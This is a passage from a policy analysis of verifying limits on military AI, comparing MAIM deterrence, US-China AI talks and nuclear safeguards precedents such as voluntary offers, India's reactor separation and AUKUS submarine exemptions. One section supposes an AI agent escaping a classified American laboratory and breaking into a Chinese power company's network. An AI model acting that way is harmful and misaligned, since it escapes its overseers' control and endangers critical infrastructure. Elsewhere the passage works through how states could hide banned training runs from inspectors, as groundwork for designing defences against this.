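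MAIM can begin without a treaty or a rival's consent, so it appeals to people who think inspection is impossible. But Hendrycks and Khoja want it to lead to inspection. They say its more stable forms would include checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and they expect fear of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept both. A state might let inspectors into a site to persuade its rival not to attack it. This is a serious challenge to the sceptics, who consider the risks of exposing a program but not the risk that a rival will attack a hidden one.

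### Whether the threat would work

Finding a large data centre is much easier than learning what its chips are doing. The same chips could serve customers one week and run a recursion the next. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft treaty, argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections.

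Suppose intelligence agencies need eight weeks to notice and confirm a recursion, and leaders need two more to decide what to do. A recursion lasting six months would leave them about sixteen weeks to act, but one lasting three weeks would end before the agencies had confirmed it. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so a government would have to risk its security on an estimate of how long one would last.

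Critics also object that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage if a rival crossed them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes states' red lines on AI as unclear, and asks whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line and that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious to everyone, while a state might have to infer a recursion from intercepted messages and could easily be wrong.

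In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, which could start a war. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival, since giving up the program would be about as bad for it as losing the program to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying in part to this commentary, blame the danger of escalation on the race for superintelligence itself. They add that a rival that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its hostile intentions by doing so.

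That last point is weak for military AI, because a classified program would be strongly protected against ordinary spies and thieves anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic attack, a "dangerously unstable situation". The paper still considers deterrence promising, though it expects it to slow AI development rather than halt it for good.

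Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That may be true, but an anonymous attack is a poor warning. Their plan relies on using early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a laboratory that did not recognise the sabotage might fix the fault and continue.

RAND researchers have proposed less threatening strategies. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. That resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable.

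### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The first US-China talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. In Peru that November, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks.

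The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that alarmed both governments. In September, the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

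The governments also promised a memorandum on preventing military crises. Their armed forces were still working on it in November, and differences within the US administration had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington that month.

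Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. That is a much narrower promise, because a general could approve an offensive and leave AI to choose every target in it.

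VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. China's account of the meeting called for AI to stay under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of the commitments since 2024 includes verification.

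Trump's public position makes US support for an international agency unlikely. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). A day later he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he would accept a bargain with Xi but not a global body. In that case, mutual inspections like those under New START would have a better chance than inspections by an agency.

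China, by contrast, is promoting an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In November 2025 Xi said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. But inspection is not among the body's listed tasks, so China's support for it is not evidence that China would open a military laboratory to inspectors.

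### Building confidence without inspectors

War on the Rocks suggests judging the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculations during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risk, which began handling cyber crises in 2013. States can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

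For AI, the simplest measure is to notify the other government of accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

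If an agent escaped from a classified American laboratory and entered a Chinese power company's network, a quick call from Washington could help persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The call would also reveal that the United States had an agent able to break in, so American officials might stay silent and hope that nobody traced the intrusion. A rule that required calls only for harm abroad would not apply if the agent never left the laboratory's network.

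Shared definitions, such as the common definition of human control that Tianjiao Jiang proposed, would make such calls easier to understand. The two governments might disagree, for example, about whether a stolen model counts as an "incident". Agreed definitions would show how each government thought about AI, but they would not reveal anything about secret programs.

The two governments could also share methods for testing models. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If both sides used the same test for skill at attacking power grids, each would know what the other meant by a pass. But a government can share a test without sharing its results, and testing before release might not cover military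 models, which a government may never release.

These exchanges could still provide indirect clues. War on the Rocks argues that once rivals share expectations about behaviour, departures from them can give early warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If a group of Chinese or American researchers suddenly stopped attending meetings on AI testing, analysts might similarly suspect secret work, but they would not know where it was or how large it was.

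### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

The record so far fits the sceptics' prediction, but it also fits a slower process in which rivals talk for years before they allow inspections. Governments' positions can change quickly. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers had almost no appetite for formal talks with China on AI governance. By the end of September the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue.

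A reciprocal site visit would be better evidence than another round of talks that the major powers had become more willing to admit inspectors. If American engineers toured a commercial data centre in Shanghai and Chinese engineers toured one in Texas, sceptics could reply that neither government had exposed anything it valued. Including a site that trained models for the armed forces would remove that objection.

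The two governments could also exchange declarations of their large chip clusters and check them against satellite images and other intelligence. If China listed forty sites and American analysts already knew of forty-three, the missing three would cast doubt on the list. But if the list included a military site that the analysts had missed, China would have revealed a secret it could have kept, which would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view.

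A refusal could also be informative if the offer was limited and fully reciprocal. Neither government has publicly proposed to the other that they open military AI sites on equal terms, so the sceptics' prediction has not been tested directly.

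## Does a military exemption stay narrow? The record of nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors have worked in nuclear-weapon states for decades, but only at civilian sites those states have offered. Nuclear safeguards provide the longest record of any technology of what happens after governments agree to inspect civilian work and exempt military work.

### Why full safeguards stop at five states

The IAEA's founding Statute lets the agency apply safeguards to projects it has assisted, and to a state's other nuclear activities if the state asks, but it does not by itself require any country to accept inspectors. That duty comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, which it does by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement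 with the IAEA.

The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 have no duty to accept comprehensive safeguards. Those safeguards exist to show that a country is not making nuclear weapons, and the NPT did not require these five to stop making them.

This gave them a commercial advantage as well as a military one. Countries with nuclear industries but no weapons worried that inspections would burden their companies while American competitors went uninspected. The United States responded by offering to open its civilian facilities to inspectors, and the other four later made offers of their own. The resulting treaties are called voluntary offer agreements.

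### The American offer, step by step

The United States signed its agreement in 1977, and it took effect in 1980. The text, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) publishes online, sets out this procedure:

1. The US government gives the IAEA a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance". The government decides which facilities qualify.
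2. The IAEA chooses facilities from the list. It has no duty to choose any particular one.
3. The operator describes the building and the flow of material through it, and American officials negotiate the details of inspection with the agency.
4. Inspectors examine records, measure the material and take samples. The United States can reject individual inspectors.
5. The government may withdraw material for military use if it notifies the agency in advance. It may also take a whole facility off the list at any time, in exceptional circumstances without advance notice.

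Japan would break its safeguards agreement if it moved plutonium from a civilian store into a weapons program, but the United States could do the same after giving notice and still comply with its own agreement. Inspectors in the United States can therefore detect only material that leaves without the required notice.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) concluded that nuclear material at the selected sites in the five nuclear-weapon states had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way that the agreements allow. It added that France, Russia and the United Kingdom had made no withdrawals from these sites that year. It did not give the same assurance for China and the United States, although a withdrawal could have an innocent explanation.

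According to *IAEA Safeguards*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the list contained close to 300 facilities in December 2020. The IAEA had selected about 20 since 1980 and was then inspecting one, a storage vault at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. Four commercial plants also sent the IAEA their accounts of nuclear material but were not inspected.

American secrecy only partly explains this. The agreement was meant to show other countries that American companies would not escape safeguards, and its preamble limits the IAEA's spending to what that purpose requires. The agency also has little reason to check whether a state that already has thousands of warheads is secretly making material for another.

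When the IAEA selects a facility to inspect in a nuclear-weapon state, it considers whether the state has promised inspections under another agreement, whether the visit would help the agency learn new methods, and whether checking exports before they leave would save work in the receiving country. An AI agency with similar priorities might inspect the United States and China mainly to train its staff for work elsewhere.

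### Ten facilities in five states

Britain's agreement took effect in 1978, France's in 1981, the Soviet Union's in 1985 and China's in 1989. The American and British offers are the broadest because they cover all nuclear facilities except those connected to national security. France, Russia and China offer only the facilities or material they choose.

All five states have since added protocols that give the agency more information. Some of these also allow "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit places beyond the facilities they routinely inspect. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of nuclear policy, compares the protocols and gives the IAEA's figures for 2024:

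| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
| France | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | 1 storage site | None |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage sites | Limited |
| United States | 1 storage site | Similar to the access that states without weapons give |

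The total was ten, the same as in 2023. In France, 17 facilities were open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and inspectors visited the three the agency had selected. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out at each site.

The American protocol gives inspectors more access but keeps the original exemption. According to the Federal Register (2008), the US government's official journal, the protocol excludes any location, information or activity that the government determines to be of direct national security significance. The government therefore kept its power to decide what inspectors could see.

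### Euratom and the Jason reactor

The 1957 treaty of the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, instead made safeguards the rule for nuclear material in every member state, including those that had or later acquired nuclear weapons. Inspectors check that operators use material as they have declared. Hiroshima Prefecture notes that all French facilities with civilian nuclear material are subject to these inspections. British ones were too, until the United Kingdom left the system at the end of 2020.

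Article 84 of the treaty forbids inspectors to discriminate according to the intended use of the material, except for defence. Safeguards do not cover material for defence needs while a state is specially processing it for that purpose, or after the state has placed it in a military establishment under an operational plan. The exemption therefore depends on what is happening to the material, and a government cannot exempt a stock of uranium just by saying that it may later want it for a weapon.

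This is considerably narrower than the American exemption. Applied to AI, it would keep the training of a general-purpose model under civilian rules until a ministry began adapting it for defence. But it is easier to commit a model to defence from the start than to commit uranium, so a ministry could claim that its training run was special processing from the first day.

Euratom's health and safety rules contained no such exception for defence, which led to a dispute over Jason, a small training reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. When Britain decommissioned the reactor, the European Commission asked for general data on its plan for disposing of the radioactive waste. Article 37 of the Euratom treaty requires members to provide such data so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate another country. Britain refused because the reactor was military, and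 the Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice in Case C-61/03.

The Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was an "indivisible objective", according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law. Radioactive waste is equally harmful whether it comes from a navy or a power company. Supporters of purpose-blind jurisdiction make much the same argument about AI models. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the court's legal adviser, Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, sided with the Commission, at least for data that would not compromise essential national security interests.

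On 12 April 2005, the court ruled for Britain. It noted that the treaty establishing the European Economic Community, which the same six states had signed on the same day as the Euratom Treaty, contained clauses to protect national defence, while the Euratom Treaty had no equivalent. The judges reasoned that the founders would have included such clauses if they had intended to regulate military activities, so the Euratom Treaty could not have been meant to apply to them. According to the ruling, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, the treaty was "not applicable to uses of nuclear energy for military purposes".

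The judgment opened a gap in EU oversight of radioactive waste, as InforMEA notes. Britain did not have to tell the Commission about its plan, even though waste from a military reactor could affect neighbouring countries. The Commission might have been able to ask again under another treaty power, but only with the support of EU governments.

The drafters of an AI agency's charter should take the ruling seriously. If the charter covered every large training run but never mentioned armed forces, a government could cite the Jason case to argue that a step as important as binding them needed explicit words. The MIRI draft treaty is safer because each state promises not to conduct forbidden training runs itself. Stating that the rules apply to military and intelligence bodies would be safer still.

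### India chooses which reactors are civilian

India never joined the NPT, so it had no duty to place all its reactors under safeguards. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, and other countries responded by restricting nuclear trade with it. In July 2005, India and the United States agreed that India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA, and that the United States would work to restore nuclear trade.

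India's 2006 separation plan would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014 and keep the other eight out. India also excluded its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and reserved the sole right to decide whether any future reactor was civilian. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting countries agreed to trade with India again.

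The inspections cover only the facilities and material that India has placed under its safeguards agreement. India's terms are stricter than the American ones in one respect, because India accepted permanent safeguards on the reactors in its plan, while the United States may withdraw a facility whenever it chooses. The deal gave inspectors access to reactors they could not otherwise have entered.

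India's choices also show how much a government can keep on the military side when it draws the line itself. Eight power reactors and a 500-megawatt prototype breeder at Kalpakkam, in southern India, remained outside safeguards, although power reactors that supply electricity to the public are hard to describe as purely military. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, India was preparing to load the breeder's first fuel in October 2025, and the reactor could substantially increase the country's plutonium production if it works. India probably still makes plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons.

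Critics of the deal also pointed out that imported uranium for the civilian reactors would let India save its own limited supply for bombs. The same could happen with AI chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips that it bought before joining an agency, split equally between its companies and its armed forces. If membership lets it import 50,000 more for its companies, it could move the original civilian chips into military data centres. Every imported chip would be where the agency expected it, but the armed forces would have twice as many chips as before. To prevent this, the agency would also have to count the chips bought before the country joined.

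### What the exemptions bought

By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them had accepted additional protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The United States and the Soviet Union would probably not have backed the NPT if it had opened their weapons plants to inspectors, so their exemption helped to create a system that covers almost every other country.

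The voluntary offers contributed less. They addressed one commercial complaint, but states also joined the NPT because they wanted civilian nuclear technology, feared that their neighbours would build bombs, or came under pressure from an ally. China and France did not join until 1992, years after both had accepted some IAEA inspections.

The drawback was that safeguards did nothing to limit the five states' arsenals. Under Article VI of the NPT, those states promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the IAEA has no power to enforce that promise. At a treaty meeting in 2024, states without nuclear weapons expressed "growing frustration" over the lack of progress, according to the yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Even so, North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, in 2003. An unequal system can last a long time if its members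 think they would be less safe without it.

Whether the exemptions stayed narrow is harder to judge. The United States listed hundreds of facilities, so it does not seem to have stretched the words "direct national security significance" to hide its civilian industry. It also had little reason to, since inspectors were unlikely to visit. India used its freedom to keep a much larger share of its power reactors outside safeguards, and the Court of Justice read a broad exemption into a treaty that had no general one. The nuclear record offers no example of a weapon state gradually accepting outside control over the part it had exempted. (Naval reactors, which states without nuclear weapons may also exempt, pose a separate problem.)

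An AI agency would have a weaker bargain to offer than the NPT did. In 1968 most countries had no nuclear weapons program to give up, and the treaty aimed mainly to prevent new ones. Safeguards could do that without covering the five existing arsenals. If the main danger from AI lies in the most capable models, the countries most likely to create that danger are the ones that would ask for the exemption, and high participation by everyone else would achieve much less.

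### A boundary that inspectors can measure

Even generous nuclear exemptions have one great advantage: inspectors can check whether material has crossed the boundary. They do this much as an accountant checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a civilian store begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 30. It should have 1,020 left. If inspectors measure 1,012, then 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which the IAEA regards as roughly enough for one bomb. The inspectors would first check whether measurement errors could explain the difference. Plutonium cannot be in a civilian store and a warhead at the same time, so diverting any of it would leave the store short.

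In *AI and the A-bomb*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the sharp division between civilian and military nuclear programs "has no analogue for AI". A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from used fuel, but no similar step separates a peaceful model from a harmful one. A system that helps chemists develop a medicine could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

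They are right about models but overstate how clearly civilian and military nuclear uses are separated. France separates plutonium commercially at La Hague, and the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The boundary holds in such plants largely because inspectors measure what enters and leaves. A technology does not need a natural division between civilian and military uses if states can create one and keep accurate accounts.

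The best reply is therefore to separate military hardware from civilian hardware. A state would put its military AI chips in particular data centres, declare the rest as civilian, and notify the agency whenever it moved chips between the two groups. Klyman and Piliero themselves accept that governments can control computing power, because few countries can make the most advanced chips. The agency would only have to verify that the civilian chips were where they should be, without deciding whether a model was peaceful.

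*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how this accounting might work. Nuclear facilities give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, with its type, form, quantity and location. Data centres could similarly submit a confidential list of their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound in principle but difficult to introduce soon, because no central body has the power to demand such lists. This is a problem for companies and researchers who want to act now, but a charter for an AI agency could grant that power.

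Counting chips still leaves a gap that has no nuclear equivalent. Suppose a state takes a civilian data centre with 50,000 chips off its list, as the American nuclear agreement would allow. At the practical speed used earlier, these chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second between them. The trillion-parameter model would take:

(6 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 3 million seconds, or about 35 days

The state could then put the data centre back on its list. Inspectors would find all 50,000 chips in place, because training does not use them up, but the finished model could already be on a military network. By contrast, a state that withdrew plutonium for a weapon could not return it and keep the weapon.

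A charter could close part of this gap by making withdrawals permanent, or by requiring owners to show what the chips had done in the meantime before a data centre could be readmitted. But a defence ministry could still rent time on chips that stayed on the list. To detect that, the agency would need evidence about the work itself, and it would have to tell a military training run from a commercial one on the same machines.

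## Can a permitted military use become a loophole? Naval reactors and AUKUS

States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, but the treaty allows some military uses of nuclear energy. These states may run naval submarines on reactors and take the fuel out of IAEA safeguards while it is in use. An AI agency would face a similar problem if its charter let states withdraw computers from inspection for some defence purposes but not others.

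### What paragraph 14 allows

The rule is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. It works in four steps:

1. The state tells the agency about the military activity. It must make clear that it has not promised elsewhere to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that none of it will go into nuclear weapons while safeguards are off.
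2. The state and the agency make an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. During that time, the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity.

The agency must agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It has no say over the submarine program itself and may not ask for classified information about it. It might therefore know that a navy holds 500 kilograms of uranium at a certain enrichment, but paragraph 14 would give inspectors no right to check.

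Paragraph 14 also gives the IAEA no test of whether the military use is genuine. The government of Iran, which belongs to the NPT, says it needs its enriched uranium, including the stock enriched to 60 per cent, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). The IAEA estimated that stock at about 440 kilograms before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors lost access to most of the sites because of the attacks and their aftermath, not because of paragraph 14. But any government that wants to keep such a stock could say it needs the uranium for submarines.

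The wording also doesn't specify where the military use begins. Uranium goes through an enrichment plant and a fuel factory before it reaches a submarine. If those steps count as military, inspectors could be unable to monitor the plants where diversion would be easiest. *Safeguards and nuclear-powered submarines*, an article in a Brazilian Navy journal, argues that the critical matter for negotiators is the points at which fuel leaves and re-enters normal safeguards.

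### How much uranium AUKUS involves

AUKUS is a 2021 pact under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Deliveries should start in the early 2030s, and the first submarine built in Australia should follow in the early 2040s. The reactors will run on highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's term for roughly one bomb's worth of material is a significant quantity, which for highly enriched uranium means 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The number in a reactor is therefore:

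significant quantities = fuel in kilograms × share of uranium-235 ÷ 25

Britain and the United States keep the amount of fuel in their submarines secret. Rauf's *Driving Nuclear Submarines Through IAEA Safeguards* gives 150 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for the reactor of the *Sevmorput*, a Russian cargo ship. At 90 per cent enrichment, that would be 5.4 significant quantities. The Australian submarines will probably carry more, because their fuel has to last for the life of the vessel. Outside analysts often assume about half a tonne per submarine, which at 93 per cent enrichment would be nearly 19 significant quantities, or about 150 for the fleet.

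These figures describe fresh fuel and depend heavily on the assumed mass. Australia would have to cut the fuel out of the reactors and process it chemically before it could make any bombs, so the figures don't show that it could make 150. But even the lower estimate is several times the amount that safeguards are meant to detect.

### The negotiations with Australia

Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make reactor fuel for the program. Its partners will deliver the reactors as complete, welded power units with the fuel already inside. The three governments said in 2022 that removing the fuel would be "extremely difficult" and would disable the submarine, according to the Newcastle Herald's *AUKUS nations deny nuclear treaty breach*.

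The AUKUS partners cannot send nuclear material or equipment to Australia until Australia has agreed an arrangement with the IAEA under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14 of the model agreement. This condition is in a treaty between the partners that has been in force since January 2025, as Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna told the IAEA's Board of Governors.

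Australia sent the IAEA early design information in March 2023. Two months later, inspectors visited the planned construction site and a naval base where crews will maintain the submarines. The director general, Rafael Grossi, reported on the talks to the Board's 35 member states each year from 2022 to 2025. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) lists the main points then still open: what the agency could verify before fuel entered the arrangement, when the exemption would apply, how long it would last, and when safeguards would resume. Meanwhile, inspectors were taking environmental samples in Australia and studying satellite images of the declared sites.

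Grossi's 2025 report again found that Australia had met its reporting duties. The talks continued in Australia in March 2026, and that June the three partners told the Board that the talks were still under way, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). The partners promised that throughout the submarines' lives the agency would be able to confirm that nobody had diverted declared material or misused declared facilities, and that Australia had no undeclared nuclear activities. By late November, no country had concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

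China has opposed the program throughout. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) objected that it would be the first transfer of naval reactors and weapon-grade uranium from a nuclear-weapon state to a state without nuclear weapons. The ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) claimed that existing safeguards could not cover the submarines effectively and asked for a consensus-based intergovernmental process. China wanted the NPT's 2026 review conference to endorse this position, but the conference ended without an agreed document, largely because of a dispute over Iran (Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

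In September 2026, the AUKUS partners replied that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval reactors and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment level if they are not for weapons and comply with safeguards. FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) also defended the IAEA's authority to negotiate directly and confidentially with a member. The partners said it was "categorically false" that the Board would be bypassed, because Grossi will send it the finished arrangement for "appropriate action".

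China is right that the case is new, and other governments have good reason to want a say in a rule that may later apply to them. But if approval required consensus, China alone could block the arrangement indefinitely. The partners' answer is also incomplete, because "appropriate action" could mean a vote to approve the arrangement or only a note that it exists, and members cannot judge the confidential terms until negotiations end.

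### Brazil and South Korea

Two other states want nuclear-powered submarines, and both plan to make more of the fuel or machinery themselves.

Brazil is negotiating with the IAEA under Article 13 of an agreement that also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, and it made its first proposal in May 2022. Brazil (2022) described its aim as "special procedures" for the fuel, which suggests modified checks rather than none. According to the IAEA (2024), the agency visited Brazilian facilities that autumn and proposed measures to protect sensitive information while giving assurance that nobody had diverted fuel from a submarine or the prototype reactor on land. Brazil was still working on the procedures in 2026.

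South Korea is at an earlier stage. The United States approved its plan in November 2025, and in September 2026 Seoul formally asked the IAEA to begin talks (The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026)). The first technical meeting took place on 8 October. South Korea would design and build the reactors itself and make their fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. It has not named a supplier.

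| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Arrives sealed and fuelled | Built in Brazil | Built in South Korea |
| Fuel | Highly enriched, from its partners | Made from uranium enriched in Brazil | Made in South Korea from imported low-enriched uranium |
| Talks by late 2026 | Arrangement still under negotiation | Special procedures still under negotiation | First technical meeting held |

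South Korean fuel would be harder to turn into a bomb than Australian fuel, because someone would have to enrich it much further. But it would pass through a Korean factory, where workers could divert some before it reached a submarine. The IAEA would have to track the fuel there without learning secrets about the reactor's design. A Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that balancing tracking and secrecy was the main challenge.

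The official also said that Washington would not supply the uranium if the IAEA talks went badly. A supplier can therefore enforce conditions that the agency cannot. Brazil enriches its own uranium, so no foreign supplier can pressure it in the same way.

China called South Korea's submarine program the second case of its kind, after AUKUS, and wanted all IAEA members to agree on the safeguards. The United States answered that the agency already had the authority to negotiate them (VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards after China objects*).

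### A precedent, but for what?

Kwong, Dalton and McDowell warn in *Making Waves* that a state could use the exception to legally remove nuclear material from monitoring, with its submarine program as cover for work on nuclear weapons. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argued in InDepthNews that the terms for Australia and Brazil would affect every state that later sought naval reactors, and he named South Korea as a possible example. South Korea has since applied, which lends his view some support, though Seoul had wanted such submarines for years and might have applied even without the Australian example.

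Supporters of AUKUS can answer that Australia is accepting checks that paragraph 14 does not require. A welded reactor makes it easier to check that the fuel is still there. If removing the fuel disables the submarine, a submarine sailing under nuclear power still has its fuel on board. The IAEA can also learn a lot by inspecting everything around the exemption. Australia would need a secret plant to turn stolen fuel into bomb material, and the IAEA will continue to look for undeclared plants across the country.

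This answer is persuasive for Australia. To use the fuel for weapons, Australia would have to destroy very expensive submarines and build a hidden industry, and its allies would probably notice. But these checks work because Australia lacks the plants that make fuel, and they would give much less assurance about a state that already had such plants. A lenient arrangement for Brazil or South Korea would therefore set a more dangerous precedent than Australia's sealed reactors. No submarine has yet gone on patrol under any such arrangement, so the only evidence so far that substitute checks work comes from promises and engineering.

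### Taking a computing cluster out of inspection

Suppose an AI treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP but allows armed forces to use AI for air-defence simulations. A state declares a cluster of 20,000 chips, then withdraws it from inspection for 90 days to run them. Under a copy of paragraph 14, the agency would learn the number and type of chips and the dates, but nothing about the work. At the practical speed used earlier, the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they could reach the banned level in:

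10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days

By the end of the 90 days, they could have done about six times the permitted amount of training. A working submarine is evidence that its fuel is still inside, but a working cluster is no evidence of what its chips have computed. To stop the exemption from hiding a banned run, the charter would need conditions like these:

- The exemption starts only after the agency has agreed to it in writing and inspectors have counted the chips. It has a fixed end date, and an extension needs a new agreement.
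- The withdrawn chips cannot reach the training limit even if they do nothing else. At their theoretical top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that allows about 1,290 chips for 90 days. The agency adds up all of a state's withdrawals, so that it cannot spread one run over several.
- For a larger cluster, inspectors first disconnect the fast links that let thousands of chips train one model together, and they seal the connections. Many simulations can run on small groups of chips. A broken seal counts as a breach unless the state can explain it.
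- The chips keep tamper-resistant records of their activity, which the agency checks when the exemption ends. If records are missing, the state has to show that no banned run took place.
- Any model that leaves the exempt site for a civilian one comes back under the rules, with a declaration of the compute that went into it. This copies the fourth step of paragraph 14, but applies it to the model as well as the chips.
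- States that export AI chips agree to stop deliveries to a country that breaks the arrangement, as Washington could withhold uranium from Seoul.

The limit on withdrawn chips is the most dependable of these conditions, because the agency can calculate it without knowing anything about the military work. But it works only if the state has no secret chips to add and does not continue a run that it began elsewhere. Generals would also dislike it, because a force that wanted 20,000 chips for simulations would get fewer than 1,300 without further checks and would have to accept seals and records to use the rest.

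## Have states ever opened military programs to inspectors? The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons inspectors have counted munitions in American and Russian military depots and stayed to watch their destruction, whereas the IAEA never inspects the nuclear-weapon states' arsenals. The inspectors had this access because the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, lets no member keep chemical weapons. *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, a text from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), includes Article I, in which every member promises never to develop, stockpile or use these weapons and to destroy any it has.

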